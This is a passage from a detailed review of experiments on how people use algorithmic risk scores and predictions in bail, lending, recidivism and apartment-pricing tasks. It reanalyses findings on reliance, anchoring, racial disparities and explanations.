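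The gap in influence disappeared in two other conditions, where people saw the score only if it seemed likely to improve on their first estimate. In one, a second algorithm predicted when the score would help. In the other, Noti and Chen used the defendants' actual outcomes to decide, which would be impossible in a real court. Participants moved about 80 percent of the way to the scores they saw, which left little room to be selective. A message warning them that their own estimate probably had a high error may have contributed.

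However, following the score closely does not remove racial differences in errors. Noti and Chen combined the gaps in false positives and false negatives into one measure, where a higher number means that errors favour white defendants more. It was 0.094 for people without a score and 0.152 for those who always saw one and could revise. The model alone had the highest figure, although it did not use race. A score can therefore increase racial disparity through its own pattern of errors, even when people apply it evenly.

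There is less evidence on gender. Green and Chen compared their results only by race and suggested that others do the same for gender and class. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, looked at both race and sex. They asked 48 laypeople to grant or deny parole to candidates whose criminal histories were balanced across the groups. Participants decided alone, with simulated AI recommendations, or with recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. Across these three conditions, the average gap between a person's accuracy for black and white candidates fell from 26.6 points to 16.7 and then 11.1, and the gap for male and female candidates fell from 24.5 points to 17.2 and then 11.0.

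These figures do not show that anyone became fairer. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap in accuracy between the groups, regardless of direction. The three conditions contained 8, 16 and 32 decisions. With so few decisions, an unbiased person will be more accurate for one group by luck, and this gap shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time for everyone would have average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, but the gaps they observed are no larger than chance would produce.

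Other evidence is also thin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Lawson and colleagues' 2024 review of 21 articles, which found little evidence of disparate impact by race or ethnicity but also few high-quality studies. Results for professionals conflict. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites evidence that Kentucky judges overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for black defendants. In a child-protection trial in *Better Together?* (2025), giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

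## Six ways of presenting a score, in bail and in lending

Green and Chen's first experiment showed the score in only one format, and people might have used it better in another. They tested this in March 2019 for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which compared five ways of showing a score and added decisions about loans.

Green and Chen judged the results by three standards. The accuracy standard requires people to predict better with the algorithm than without it. The reliability standard requires them to evaluate their own performance and the algorithm's correctly, and to follow the algorithm more when it is more accurate. The fairness standard requires that their response to the algorithm not depend on race, gender or other sensitive attributes. Nearly every format met the accuracy standard, but none consistently met the other two. The failure on reliability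 is hard to interpret because participants knew almost nothing that the models did not.

### Two tasks and six conditions

The 1,156 people in the bail task saw scores from a model with the same five inputs as before and an AUC of 0.66. They judged defendants from a new pool of 300, of whom 32 percent had violated the terms of release. The 732 people in the lending task judged 300 loans that Lending Club issued in 2015, of which 26 percent defaulted. The lending model used the applicant's income, credit score and home ownership, along with the loan's size, interest rate, length and monthly payment. Its AUC was 0.71.

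Each participant judged 40 profiles, with the same answer scale and payments as in the first experiment. Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to six conditions.

| Condition | What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | The profile only | 191 | 112 |
| Plain score | The profile and the score together | 200 | 124 |
| Score as default | The same, with the score already filled in as the answer | 195 | 129 |
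| Own answer first | The profile, then the score and a chance to revise | 186 | 131 |
| Explanation | The profile, the score and the facts that had notably raised or lowered it | 174 | 123 |
| Outcome feedback | The profile and the score, then the real outcome after each answer | 210 | 113 |

The default condition imitates agencies that presume the score is right and require staff to justify any override. Green and Chen hoped that explanations would stop people from counting a criminal record twice, as participants in the first experiment seemed to have done. Feedback was a form of training, although no court or lender could learn the outcome of a case so quickly.

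### How much each format improved predictions

Green and Chen measured each format's gain, the share of the distance between unaided people and the model that it closed:

gain = (reward with this format − reward with no score) ÷ (model's reward − reward with no score)

| | Bail: average reward | Bail: gain | Loans: average reward | Loans: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
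| Outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.011 | 0.779 | 0.327 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.464 | 0.802 | 0.682 |
| Own answer first | 0.782 | 0.603 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

Recalculating these gains from the rounded rewards gives only approximately the same figures. Neither filling in the score as a default nor explaining it made a significant difference compared with showing the plain score in either task. Formats that produced larger gains in one task tended to produce larger gains in the other, with a correlation of 0.96.

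Green and Chen calculated how much the model's accuracy would have to change for the plain score to produce the same results as other presentations. In bail, the model would have to be 0.9 percent more accurate to match the results for people who answered first and 2.5 percent less accurate to match those for people who got feedback. The figures for lending were 1.4 and 2.9 percent.

The accuracy standard was easy to meet because unaided people predicted badly. Giving every case a risk of 30 percent would have produced an accuracy of about 0.781 in bail and 0.806 in lending. People shown the plain score did worse than this constant guess in both tasks. People who answered before seeing the score only matched the constant guess in bail and did slightly better in lending.

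The advantage of answering first over the plain score is also less certain than its p-values suggest (0.041 in bail and 0.019 in lending). The tests appear to treat each prediction as a separate observation, as one of the tests in the first experiment did. The advantage did appear in both tasks, which is more reassuring. When Noti and Chen repeated the answer-first condition with the same 300 defendants, unaided people averaged 0.719, people who answered first 0.770 and the model 0.802. That is a gain of about 0.61, close to the original 0.603. But their experiment had no plain-score condition, so it can't show whether answering first is better than seeing the score straight away.

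### Why outcome feedback hurt

People in the feedback condition used the score much more at first than later. In bail, 43 percent of them gave exactly the score as their first prediction. After they saw the first outcome, the share fell to an average of 26 percent over the other 39 predictions. Their predictions also moved towards the ends of the scale. Predictions of 0 percent became 1.8 times as common after the first case in bail and 2.8 times as common in lending.

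The outcome was always yes or no, and Green and Chen concluded that many participants had started to treat their own predictions as yes-or-no answers too. The mistake is understandable because, in hindsight, the best prediction for each case was always 0 or 100 percent. Someone who predicted 30 percent for a defendant who then complied earned 0.91, and would have earned 1 by predicting 0. If the defendant violated, the best prediction would have been 100. But participants couldn't know in advance which would be right, and predicting 0 for everyone in the bail pool would have earned an average of only 0.68.

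Participants also learn little from outcomes about whether the scores are sound. If ten of the 40 defendants have a score of 30 percent, anywhere from one to five of them could easily violate even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Hullman and colleagues point out that people can learn very little from any single outcome, so experiments that rely on feedback tend to need many trials. Feedback helped the participants in Lin and colleagues' study mainly by teaching them that violent rearrest was rare. Green and Chen's participants could already learn the general level of risk from the scores.

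### Why answering first helped

People who answered before seeing the score made better initial predictions than people in the no-score condition, even though both groups based those predictions on the profile alone.

| Average reward | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Answering first, initial prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answering first, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |

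About two thirds of the improvement in bail, and three quarters in lending, therefore came before participants saw the score for the case they were judging. Green and Chen attribute this to training, since participants had seen the scores for earlier cases. In bail the initial predictions improved over the 40 cases, while in lending they improved sharply after the first one. Such a quick improvement suggests that people mostly learned the sensible range of answers, since they couldn't learn from one score how income or interest rates relate to default.

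Noti and Chen found signs of the same thing. In their answer-first condition, 58 percent of initial predictions were at least as accurate as the score, compared with 52 percent among people who never saw a score. But the initial predictions did not clearly earn higher rewards, and they did not improve significantly over time. Participants had also partly learned to imitate the model. The model never gave a risk of zero, and only 2 percent of their predictions were zero, compared with 10.5 percent for unaided people.

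Noti and Chen consider this a loss, because unaided people earned more when they predicted zero than they did on average across all their predictions. But people presumably answer zero for the defendants who look safest, and any low estimate for those defendants usually earns a high reward. If the true risk is 10 percent, answering zero earns 0.90 on average and answering 10 percent earns 0.91.

They also reanalysed Green and Chen's data and found that 36 percent of initial bail predictions were closer to the outcome than the score was. In about a third of these cases, people moved their prediction further from the outcome after seeing the score. But a prediction can be closer to the outcome without being a better estimate of the risk. Someone who predicts 10 percent for defendants whose true risk is 30 percent will be closer than an accurate score about 70 percent of the time, yet will earn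 less on average (0.75 instead of 0.79). These figures therefore don't show that participants often caught the model's mistakes and then deferred to it.

People earned more in the formats where they matched the score more often (p = 0.012 in bail and 0.055 in lending). The better formats seem to have worked by bringing people's predictions closer to the model's, and there is no sign that they helped anyone find its errors.

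### The reliability results

For the reliability standard, Green and Chen ran three analyses for each format. They compared people's confidence with their performance, people's ratings of the model's accuracy with its performance on the cases they saw, and the score's influence on each prediction with the score's own Brier reward in that case. In the table, "right" means a significant relationship in the desired direction, "wrong" means one in the opposite direction, and "none" means no significant relationship. Each cell gives the result for bail, then for lending.

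| | Confidence | Rating of the model | Reliance on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | none, none | none, none | wrong, none |
| Score as default | none, wrong | none, wrong | none, none |
| Own answer first | none, wrong | wrong, wrong | none, none |
| Explanation | none, none | none, none | wrong, right |
| Outcome feedback | none, none | none, none | wrong, none |

Only one of the 30 results is in the desired direction. In lending, people who saw explanations relied more on the score in cases where it was more accurate (p = 0.006). In bail, people who saw the same kind of explanation relied less on it in such cases. Even the lending result could be luck, because with ten tests of reliance, at least one p-value that low would occur about 6 percent of the time if there were no real relationships.

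Most participants never learned any outcomes, so their ratings of the model have the same weakness as those in the first experiment. The feedback condition was a fairer test because participants saw 40 scores and 40 outcomes, but their ratings still had no significant relationship with the model's performance. As in the first experiment, however, the model's performance differed between participants only because they happened to draw different cases.

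The significant negative results for ratings may come from the analysis, which held each participant's own performance constant. Suppose two people both average 0.78, while the model averages 0.80 on the first person's cases and 0.84 on the second's. The second person probably departed further from the model's scores, perhaps because they trusted the scores less. If so, they would rate the model lower even though it did better on their cases, without having misread any evidence about it.

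The negative results for confidence more plausibly reflect how people behave. Confident participants may have departed from the score more often, which usually cost them money. But there were only two such results, both in lending and both close to the threshold for significance (p = 0.03 and 0.047).

### What the reliance test can show

The analysis of reliance assumes that participants could have had some idea of when the score would be accurate. But the lending profiles contained only the model's seven inputs, and the bail profiles contained only the bail model's inputs plus race and gender. To protect defendants' privacy, Green and Chen used only bail profiles shared by at least three people in the records, so defendants with the same profile could have had different outcomes.

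When two defendants with the same profile have different outcomes, the same score counts as accurate for one and inaccurate for the other. A participant could show calibrated reliance in this analysis only by following the score more closely for the defendant for whom it was accurate, and could do that only by luck.

Even an ideal participant would show no relationship between reliance and accuracy. If the model is sound and a person has no other information, the best policy is to copy every score, so influence is 1 whether the score turns out to be accurate or not. Someone who moved halfway to every score without thinking would also show no relationship. A result of "none" therefore can't distinguish perfect use of the score from careless use. Participants' rewards show that they weren't using it perfectly, but the test of reliance adds little to that.

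The three negative results in bail need another explanation. A calibrated score of 10 percent has an average accuracy of 0.91, while a score of 50 percent has 0.75, so low scores tend to count as more accurate. If people resist low scores more than middling ones, their reliance will fall as the score's accuracy rises. That would be an important mistake in a bail hearing, but it would not show that people are drawn to faulty scores.

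Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a way to state the underlying problem. They define the value of information as the amount by which it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if used optimally. They use this to measure what an AI system adds to a person's knowledge, and the same definition can measure what a person adds to a score:

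value added by the person = value of the score and the person's information together − value of the score alone

If the person has only the model's inputs and the model uses them well, the two terms on the right are equal, and even a perfect reasoner could only match the model. But the model may have used its inputs imperfectly, and Green and Chen rounded its scores to the nearest 10 percent, so the true difference was probably a little above zero.

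Amin and colleagues also analyse people who treat an AI recommendation as independent of what they already know and so count shared evidence twice. In their theory, when enough of the evidence is shared, the best choice is to have either the person or the AI decide alone, depending on how good the AI is. Green and Chen's results fit this pattern, since the model alone beat every group of assisted people. But the theory covers only the quality of decisions, and courts have other reasons to keep a judge, such as a defendant's right to hear and challenge the claims against them.

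Noti and Chen's experiment gives some direct evidence that participants had little to add to the model's predictions. People who saw the score only when the second algorithm predicted that it would help averaged 0.781 on the Brier reward, below the model's 0.801. They beat the model by 0.622 to 0.602 on another measure, one minus the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, but that measure favours extreme answers. When the true risk is 30 percent, answering zero averages 0.70 on it and answering 30 percent averages 0.58.

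Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a better way to assess reliance. They measure the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely separately from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. When the score is sound and a person has no extra information, they should always follow it, so every departure is underreliance.

Replacing a sound score with a reader's own estimate lowers the average reward more when the two are further apart. The loss is 0.01 if they differ by 10 points and 0.09 if they differ by 30. Someone who insists on using their own judgment half the time would therefore lose less by using it where the two estimates nearly agree. An experimenter could check whether people do this without asking them to predict anyone's outcome.

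A judge or loan officer may have information the model lacks, but Tan and colleagues warn that this information can also mislead people. Having different information also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured this in a task unrelated to crime or credit, where the AI and the participants relied on different visual clues. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the information that could have improved decisions, compared with about 15 percent for the decisions of unaided people and only about 30 percent for those of people who had the AI's help.

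In their 2020 summary, Green and Chen warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions adopt algorithms to improve on human decisions and then ask the same humans to check the algorithms. Their experiments partly support this concern, because people who had the same facts as a sound model tended to make its predictions worse when they adjusted them. But neither experiment included deliberately faulty scores.

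### Racial gaps in each format

The lending records did not include race, so Green and Chen tested the fairness standard only in bail. They used the same two measures of disparate interactions as in their first experiment. When the plain score was higher than the average unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. This influence was greater for black defendants in all five formats, and the difference was significant in three.

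| Black defendants minus white defendants | Plain score | Outcome feedback | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of higher scores | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Average deviation from the score | 2.3 points | 4.1 points | 0.6 points |

By these figures, answering first reduced the influence gap by 81.5 percent and the gap in deviations by 73.9 percent, compared with the plain score. Scores lower than the unaided estimate reduced predictions more for white defendants in every format, but this gap was significant only among people who answered first, where it was 0.05.

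The 81.5 percent figure compares two different measurements. For people who answered first, Green and Chen measured influence from each person's own initial prediction. In the other formats, they had to use the average prediction of the no-score group. That average could be as little as 5 points from the score, so calculating influence again sometimes meant dividing by a small number. If the average was 35 percent and the score was 40, a participant who answered 60 would have an influence of 5. The p-value for the plain score implies that its gap of 0.38 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.6. The first experiment used a similar format and found a gap of only 0.14.

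Measuring from a person's own initial prediction also hides any racial bias in that prediction. Someone who initially overestimates the risk for black defendants and then treats every score alike will show no gap in influence. The small gap among people who made a prediction before seeing the score seems real, since Noti and Chen later found a gap of 0.08 in the same condition. It remains uncertain how much larger the gap is when people see the score straight away.

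The deviations are easier to compare, because Green and Chen calculated them the same way in every format. People who answered first ended up, on average, 0.4 points above the score for black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. With feedback, the averages were 1.3 points above and 2.8 points below. The move towards extreme answers could account for much of that wider gap. In this pool, 40 percent of black defendants and 21 percent of white defendants had violated their terms, and black defendants had more prior arrests on average. People who push estimates for long records towards 100 percent and estimates for short records towards zero will widen the racial gap even if they pay no attention to race.

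## Altered scores and the order in which advice is shown

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019), in *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment*, deliberately made COMPAS scores too high or too low before showing them to people. Green and Chen's participants had seen only scores from sound models. The altered scores greatly shifted people's own risk ratings. In two other experiments, people who saw genuine predictions seldom changed a yes-or-no answer. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person's rating can move a long way towards a score without their answer changing from "no" to "yes".

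### Raising and lowering COMPAS scores

Vaccaro and Waldo took 40 defendants from the Broward County records and wrote short profiles like Dressel and Farid's, adding each defendant's race. Mechanical Turk workers scored each defendant's risk and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The workers earned $1, plus $2 if more than 65 percent of their predictions were right.

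The first experiment used genuine scores. The 75 people who saw them were right 51.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for the 75 who saw only the profiles, a difference that chance could explain. COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. The similar accuracy of the two groups does not prove that people ignored the scores, since the scores could have improved some answers and worsened about as many others.

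In the second experiment, one group saw every score lowered by three points and another saw every score raised by three, with all scores kept between 0 and 10. A defendant with a real score of 5 appeared as a 2 or an 8. People shown the lowered scores rated the same defendants at 3.88 on average, and those shown the raised scores rated them at 5.96 (p < 0.0001). The first average is 35 percent below the second. Vaccaro and Waldo give the difference as 42.3 percent, which is the gap divided by the midpoint of the two averages.

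They also calculated an anchoring index, a standard measure of how far estimates follow a number that people have seen:

anchoring index = (average estimate after the high number − average estimate after the low number) ÷ (high number − low number)

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means estimates moved as far as the number did. Vaccaro and Waldo report an average of 57 percent across the 40 defendants, which is hard to reconcile with the group averages. The scores shown to the two groups differed by six points unless one hit the end of the scale. If the real scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, the scores shown differed by 5.1 points on average. The groups' average estimates differed by 2.08 points, about 41 percent of that. On either figure, people followed a large part of the change.

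Vaccaro and Waldo report no measure of suspicion, so their results don't show whether anyone noticed that the scores were false. Participants described using the score as a starting point or as a check on their own view. The design gave them little reason to be suspicious. Each participant's scores were all wrong in the same direction, and the order of the defendants stayed almost the same, so no single score stood out. COMPAS scores also aren't percentages, and a layperson has no independent idea of what a 5 should look like.

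Following every score to the same partial degree limits the harm from bad scores, but also the benefit from good ones. Someone who always moves 41 percent of the way from their own estimate to the score avoids 59 percent of a planted error without noticing it, and loses 59 percent of the correction that a sound score would have made.

### Anchoring and reasonable trust

Vaccaro and Waldo attribute the effect to anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls later judgments toward it. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African nations belonged to the United Nations. The average guess was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments on anchoring in legal decisions. In one, by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), judges who rolled a low number on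 loaded dice proposed an average sentence of five months for a shoplifter, compared with eight months for those who rolled a high number.

Anchoring and ordinary trust in an adviser would both move participants' answers towards the COMPAS score, so the movement alone can't show which was the cause. Vaccaro and Waldo told participants that COMPAS was software for predicting crime, and someone who believed this had good reason to move towards its score, because a risk score normally contains information about the defendant. Any influence from the wheel in the United Nations experiment is a mistake, because a number spun on a wheel contains no information about the United Nations.

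One way to separate the effect of trust in the score from that of anchoring is to show everyone the same score but vary when they see it. Trust should have much the same effect whenever people see the score, while anchoring should be stronger if they see it before forming a view.

### What an altered score can test

In the earlier example, a clerk's mistake made a risk of 20 percent appear as 60 percent. One in five such defendants would reoffend, and a researcher who judged scores by outcomes would call 60 percent the better prediction for them. The researcher would then count a participant who rightly distrusted the false score as having rejected good advice.

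An experimenter who deliberately alters a risk score knows the size of the error without waiting for an outcome. Other participants can judge the same defendant with the original score, so differences between defendants cannot explain the result. The original score may be somewhat wrong, so altering it will sometimes improve it by accident, but over many defendants, large alterations will worsen the scores much more than they improve them.

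To test whether participants can detect altered scores, the profile must also contain something that fits badly with the altered score, and each participant should see accurate scores as well as altered ones. A researcher could then subtract the influence of the altered scores from that of the accurate ones. Vaccaro and Waldo's second experiment had no accurate scores, so it measures how much altered scores influence participants but not whether they have less influence than accurate ones.

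### Yes-or-no advice after a first answer

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) gave people genuine advice after they had answered. Their first study had 103 US participants from Prolific, an online recruitment service for researchers, and 74 percent said they had served on a jury. Each person read 50 Broward County profiles and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was 68 percent accurate overall, and could change their answer. The researchers built the program, a statistical model, to predict this same outcome because it was unclear what a COMPAS score represents. Participants received a flat fee.

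People changed their answer in 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this as evidence that advice has a modest effect. But in 3,692 cases, participants already agreed with the program, so the advice gave them no reason to change. In the other 1,458 cases, they switched to the program's answer 340 times, or 23 percent. In the remaining 50 changes, people moved away from advice they had initially agreed with.

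Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people responded more to advice that a defendant would not reoffend. Their counts suggest the opposite when the comparison is limited to disagreements.

| | Program predicted reoffending | Program predicted no reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Participants disagreed before the advice | 309 | 1,149 |
| Participants disagreed after the advice | 229 | 939 |
| Reduction | 26 percent | 18 percent |

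Overall, participants changed more answers towards "no" than towards "yes" because they had predicted reoffending far more often than the program did, which gave them many more chances to change in that direction. They took a smaller share of those chances than of their chances to change towards "yes".

### Whether people treated correct advice differently

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also reported that participants could partly sense when the advice was right. When the program predicted reoffending and the case was an easy one for COMPAS, they estimated a 98 percent chance that participants gave the same prediction if the defendant did reoffend, and 86 percent if not. This result is weak because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, it disappears when the analysis accounts for some defendants attracting more predictions of reoffending than others. The counts of answers also imply that the program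 predicted reoffending for only 16 of the 50 defendants (the text gives 18) and was wrong about perhaps four of them. Even thousands of answers about so few people can't show much about correct and incorrect advice in general.

The analysis also used participants' final predictions instead of the changes they made. People and the program are given the same facts, so they will often agree on clear cases, where both tend to be right. Participants could therefore agree with the program more often when it is right without evaluating its advice at all.

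The change in accuracy is a better indication of whether participants could tell correct advice from incorrect advice. They were right 60.2 percent of the time before the advice and 61.6 percent afterwards. If the program was right about 68 percent of these 50 defendants, it must have been right in about 930 of the 1,458 disagreements. If participants had made their 340 switches to the program's answer, and their 50 switches away from it, without regard to whether the advice was correct, their accuracy would have risen by about 1.4 percentage points, the same as the actual rise. On this evidence, they accepted correct and incorrect advice at about the same rate, roughly 23 percent.

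Like most of the earlier experiments, this one counted advice as incorrect when it did not match the defendant's outcome. People did not detect errors in individual cases, which may have been impossible with the facts they had, but this result doesn't show how they would have treated a faulty recommendation.

### Seeing the score first or second

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, ran the comparison that can separate anchoring from trust. Their 531 Mechanical Turk workers each judged 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania, of whom 42 percent were rearrested within three years. Participants estimated each person's probability of rearrest from 0 to 100 percent, then predicted yes or no whether the person would be rearrested. They could earn $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy on both questions.

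Participants judged the first 14 people without a risk score and learned each outcome. For the next 25, they saw a score but no outcomes. The score appeared with the profile for 260 randomly chosen participants, while the other 271 gave both answers first, then saw the score and could revise their answers. Everyone saw the last profile and its score together. Participants read in the instructions that the model was well calibrated and had all the information in the profiles, plus some more.

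| For the 25 profiles with a score | Score shown with the profile | Own answer first, before the score | Own answer first, after the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the score | 16.1 points | 18.8 points | 13.3 points |
| Yes-or-no answers that matched the model | 65.4 percent | 61.7 percent | 65.4 percent |
| Yes-or-no accuracy | 57.4 percent | 56.7 percent | 57.6 percent |

People who committed to an answer before seeing the score ended up closer to it than people who saw it straight away, although anchoring should have had the opposite effect. If both groups would have started 18.8 points from the score, seeing it straight away brought people 2.7 points closer and seeing it second brought them 5.5 points closer. Fogliato and colleagues treated all predictions as independent when they tested this difference, which overstates its certainty, but it is probably too large to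 be chance. Even if participants' average distances from the score typically varied by 10 points, a difference of 2.8 points between groups of this size would be about three times its standard error.

The researchers suggest that people who saw the score immediately may have wanted to show that they weren't just copying it, while those who answered before seeing it had already shown this. A simpler possibility is that asking for a second answer drew attention to the score, since nothing else had changed. Participants who answered first reported revising their estimates in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent in the other group.

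The order did not affect accuracy, unlike in Green and Chen's bail and lending tasks, where people who answered before seeing the advice did better. Neither group predicted well. The model was right about 66 percent of the time, and answering "no" for everyone would have been right 58 percent of the time.

The score still influenced people who answered before seeing it, by an average of 0.37, which is close to the 41 percent implied by Vaccaro and Waldo's averages. Fogliato and colleagues did not find anchoring, meaning any extra influence from seeing the score first. Their result makes it more likely that Vaccaro and Waldo's participants followed the false scores because they took them for genuine information. If so, the order in which people saw the score mattered less than what they believed about it.

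Influence was higher when the score was above a person's first estimate (0.45) than when it was below it (0.33). Disagreements in the Grgić-Hlača data show a pattern in the same direction. If this also holds for faulty scores, a score that is too high would distort people's estimates more than one that is too low by the same amount. Vaccaro and Waldo's second experiment can't show this because it had no group that saw the true scores.

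### An accidental run of mistakes

In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, a programming fault caused 188 participants to see first all the people whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, then all those it had got wrong. The model was right about 16 or 17 of the 25 people, so these participants ended with eight or nine consecutive wrong predictions. They trusted the model about as much as 130 participants who saw a similar mixture in random order, and their estimates were about as far from its scores.

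Participants got no feedback at this stage, so they couldn't have known that the model had begun to fail. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately arranged a similar run of mistakes and told participants every outcome. People who initially saw mostly wrong advice were no less likely to follow the program later, but each group had only 20 participants. In both experiments, the advice was wrong because individual cases happened to turn out differently than predicted, which is a poor test of how people would respond to a run of visibly strange scores.

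### How the choice of measure changes the result

Many studies collect probabilities and count anything above 50 percent as a prediction of rearrest, as Lin and colleagues did. Fogliato and colleagues asked participants for both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. Participants predicted rearrest in about a quarter of the cases where they put the risk below 50 percent. Only a third applied the 50 percent cutoff consistently, and most didn't use any fixed cutoff.

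Participants were about equally accurate whether researchers scored their yes-or-no answers or their probability estimates, but the mix of errors differed. The yes-or-no answers had a false positive rate of 49.2 percent and a false negative rate of 32.0 percent. Converting the probability estimates to yes-or-no answers at a 50 percent cutoff gave rates of 40.8 and 40.4 percent. A study that collected only probabilities would have made these participants look less likely to wrongly label someone a future offender.

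The same problem affects measures of reliance. After seeing the score, people changed their yes-or-no answer in only 10.2 percent of cases, even though their probability estimates moved more than a third of the way to the score. Someone who first estimates 75 percent, sees a score of 45 and moves to 64 has been influenced considerably but still answers "yes". A person who agreed exactly with a score of 45 percent and answered "yes" would count as disagreeing with the model, because the researchers converted its scores to yes or no at 50 percent.

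Fogliato and colleagues also warn against using session length to measure effort. Participants took a median of 10 seconds per answer and often spent much of their time on a few profiles, probably because they took breaks. Discarding the fastest answers did not change the finding on anchoring.

Some participants may also have failed to react to a score because they did not read it. Each attention check was a profile containing a sentence that said whether the person had been rearrested, and participants only had to repeat this as their prediction. About 900 of the 1,438 workers who tried the survey failed a check. Someone who guessed would have a one in eight chance of passing all three checks. If everyone who failed was guessing, about 130 other guessers would have passed and made up nearly a quarter of the final sample.

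Fogliato and colleagues found no racial difference in the score's influence, contrary to Green and Chen, but they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.001. Noti and Chen found a gap in their replication with a p-value just under 0.02. A gap with a similar p-value would not have counted as significant in Fogliato and colleagues' study.

### Why the same kind of advice looks strong or weak

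| | Vaccaro and Waldo, second experiment | Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, first study | Fogliato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | COMPAS score moved by up to three points | Genuine yes-or-no prediction | Genuine percentage |
| Timing | With the profile | After a first answer | Either |
| Main measure | Risk score | Yes or no | Percentage, and yes or no |
| Response | Averages 2.1 points apart | 7.6 percent of answers changed | Influence of 0.37; 10.2 percent of yes-or-no answers changed |

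The type of answer explains much of the contrast. Fogliato and colleagues found both a substantial and a small effect in the same people, depending on the question. Vaccaro and Waldo's two experiments fit this explanation, because showing genuine scores did not detectably change the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, while altering the scores clearly changed people's ratings.

The advice also differed in how much it could change participants' answers. Participants in the Grgić-Hlača study already agreed with 72 percent of the program's predictions before seeing them. Vaccaro and Waldo showed their two groups scores that differed by up to six points. The effect of a large, deliberate difference in scores is easier to detect in people's answers than the effect of advice that mostly repeats what they already think.

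Timing is a less convincing explanation, because seeing the score second did not weaken its effect in the one experiment that varied the order. Participants in the Grgić-Hlača study were told that the advice was 68 percent accurate, which may have made them more cautious. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but did not test advice without a stated accuracy for comparison.

None of these experiments gave participants a mixture of sound and altered scores. A closer case occurred at a child-maltreatment hotline, where a technical fault caused a risk tool to show call workers some scores that misestimated the risk. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the workers' decisions agreed more with the tool after it was introduced, but that workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. These workers were professionals and could compare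 the score with what they had learned from the call, unlike people reading a short profile online.

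## Whether explanations help people spot a wrong prediction

Unlike the hotline workers, people who see only a score and a short profile have little to check the score against. A common proposal is to show them how the model reached its prediction, so that they will reject it if the reasons look bad. Green and Chen explained bail and loan scores to participants and found no clear benefit, but those scores were sound, so there were few errors to find.

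### Apartment prices with a visible flaw

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, one of the most careful tests of this idea, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. This is not a risk prediction, so the results apply to risk scores only by analogy. But the task let the researchers pick apartments for which the model was wrong in a way that anyone could notice from the listing.

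Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Four of the five groups also saw a price predicted by a linear regression, a formula that adds a fixed amount for each unit of each input. For two of these groups, the formula used only bathrooms and size, and for the other two it used all eight facts. In each pair, one group saw the formula and its weights, and the other saw only the predicted price. The two formulas were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, so only the presentation differed.

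People practiced on ten apartments with real prices, then judged ten ordinary new ones, followed by two odd ones. The first odd apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the second, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predicted price for the invented apartment was $700,000 higher than for an otherwise identical one with one bathroom.

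Seeing the two-input formula made people better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. Following them would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't (p = 0.003). Three more experiments with new participants tested when this happens.

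| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | People guessed the model's prediction before seeing it | Worse |
| Second | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Worse |
| Third | 1,000 | People estimated every price before learning there was a model | No significant difference |
| Fourth | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction; half saw a warning about the odd layout | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

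The results for the real two-bathroom apartment are less clear. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula made larger errors, but their distance from the model's price did not differ significantly from other people's. These findings are hard to reconcile because, for any estimate between the true price and the model's price, being further from one means being equally closer to the other. In both experiments, people with no model priced this apartment better than people with one, although the model had helped on ordinary apartments.

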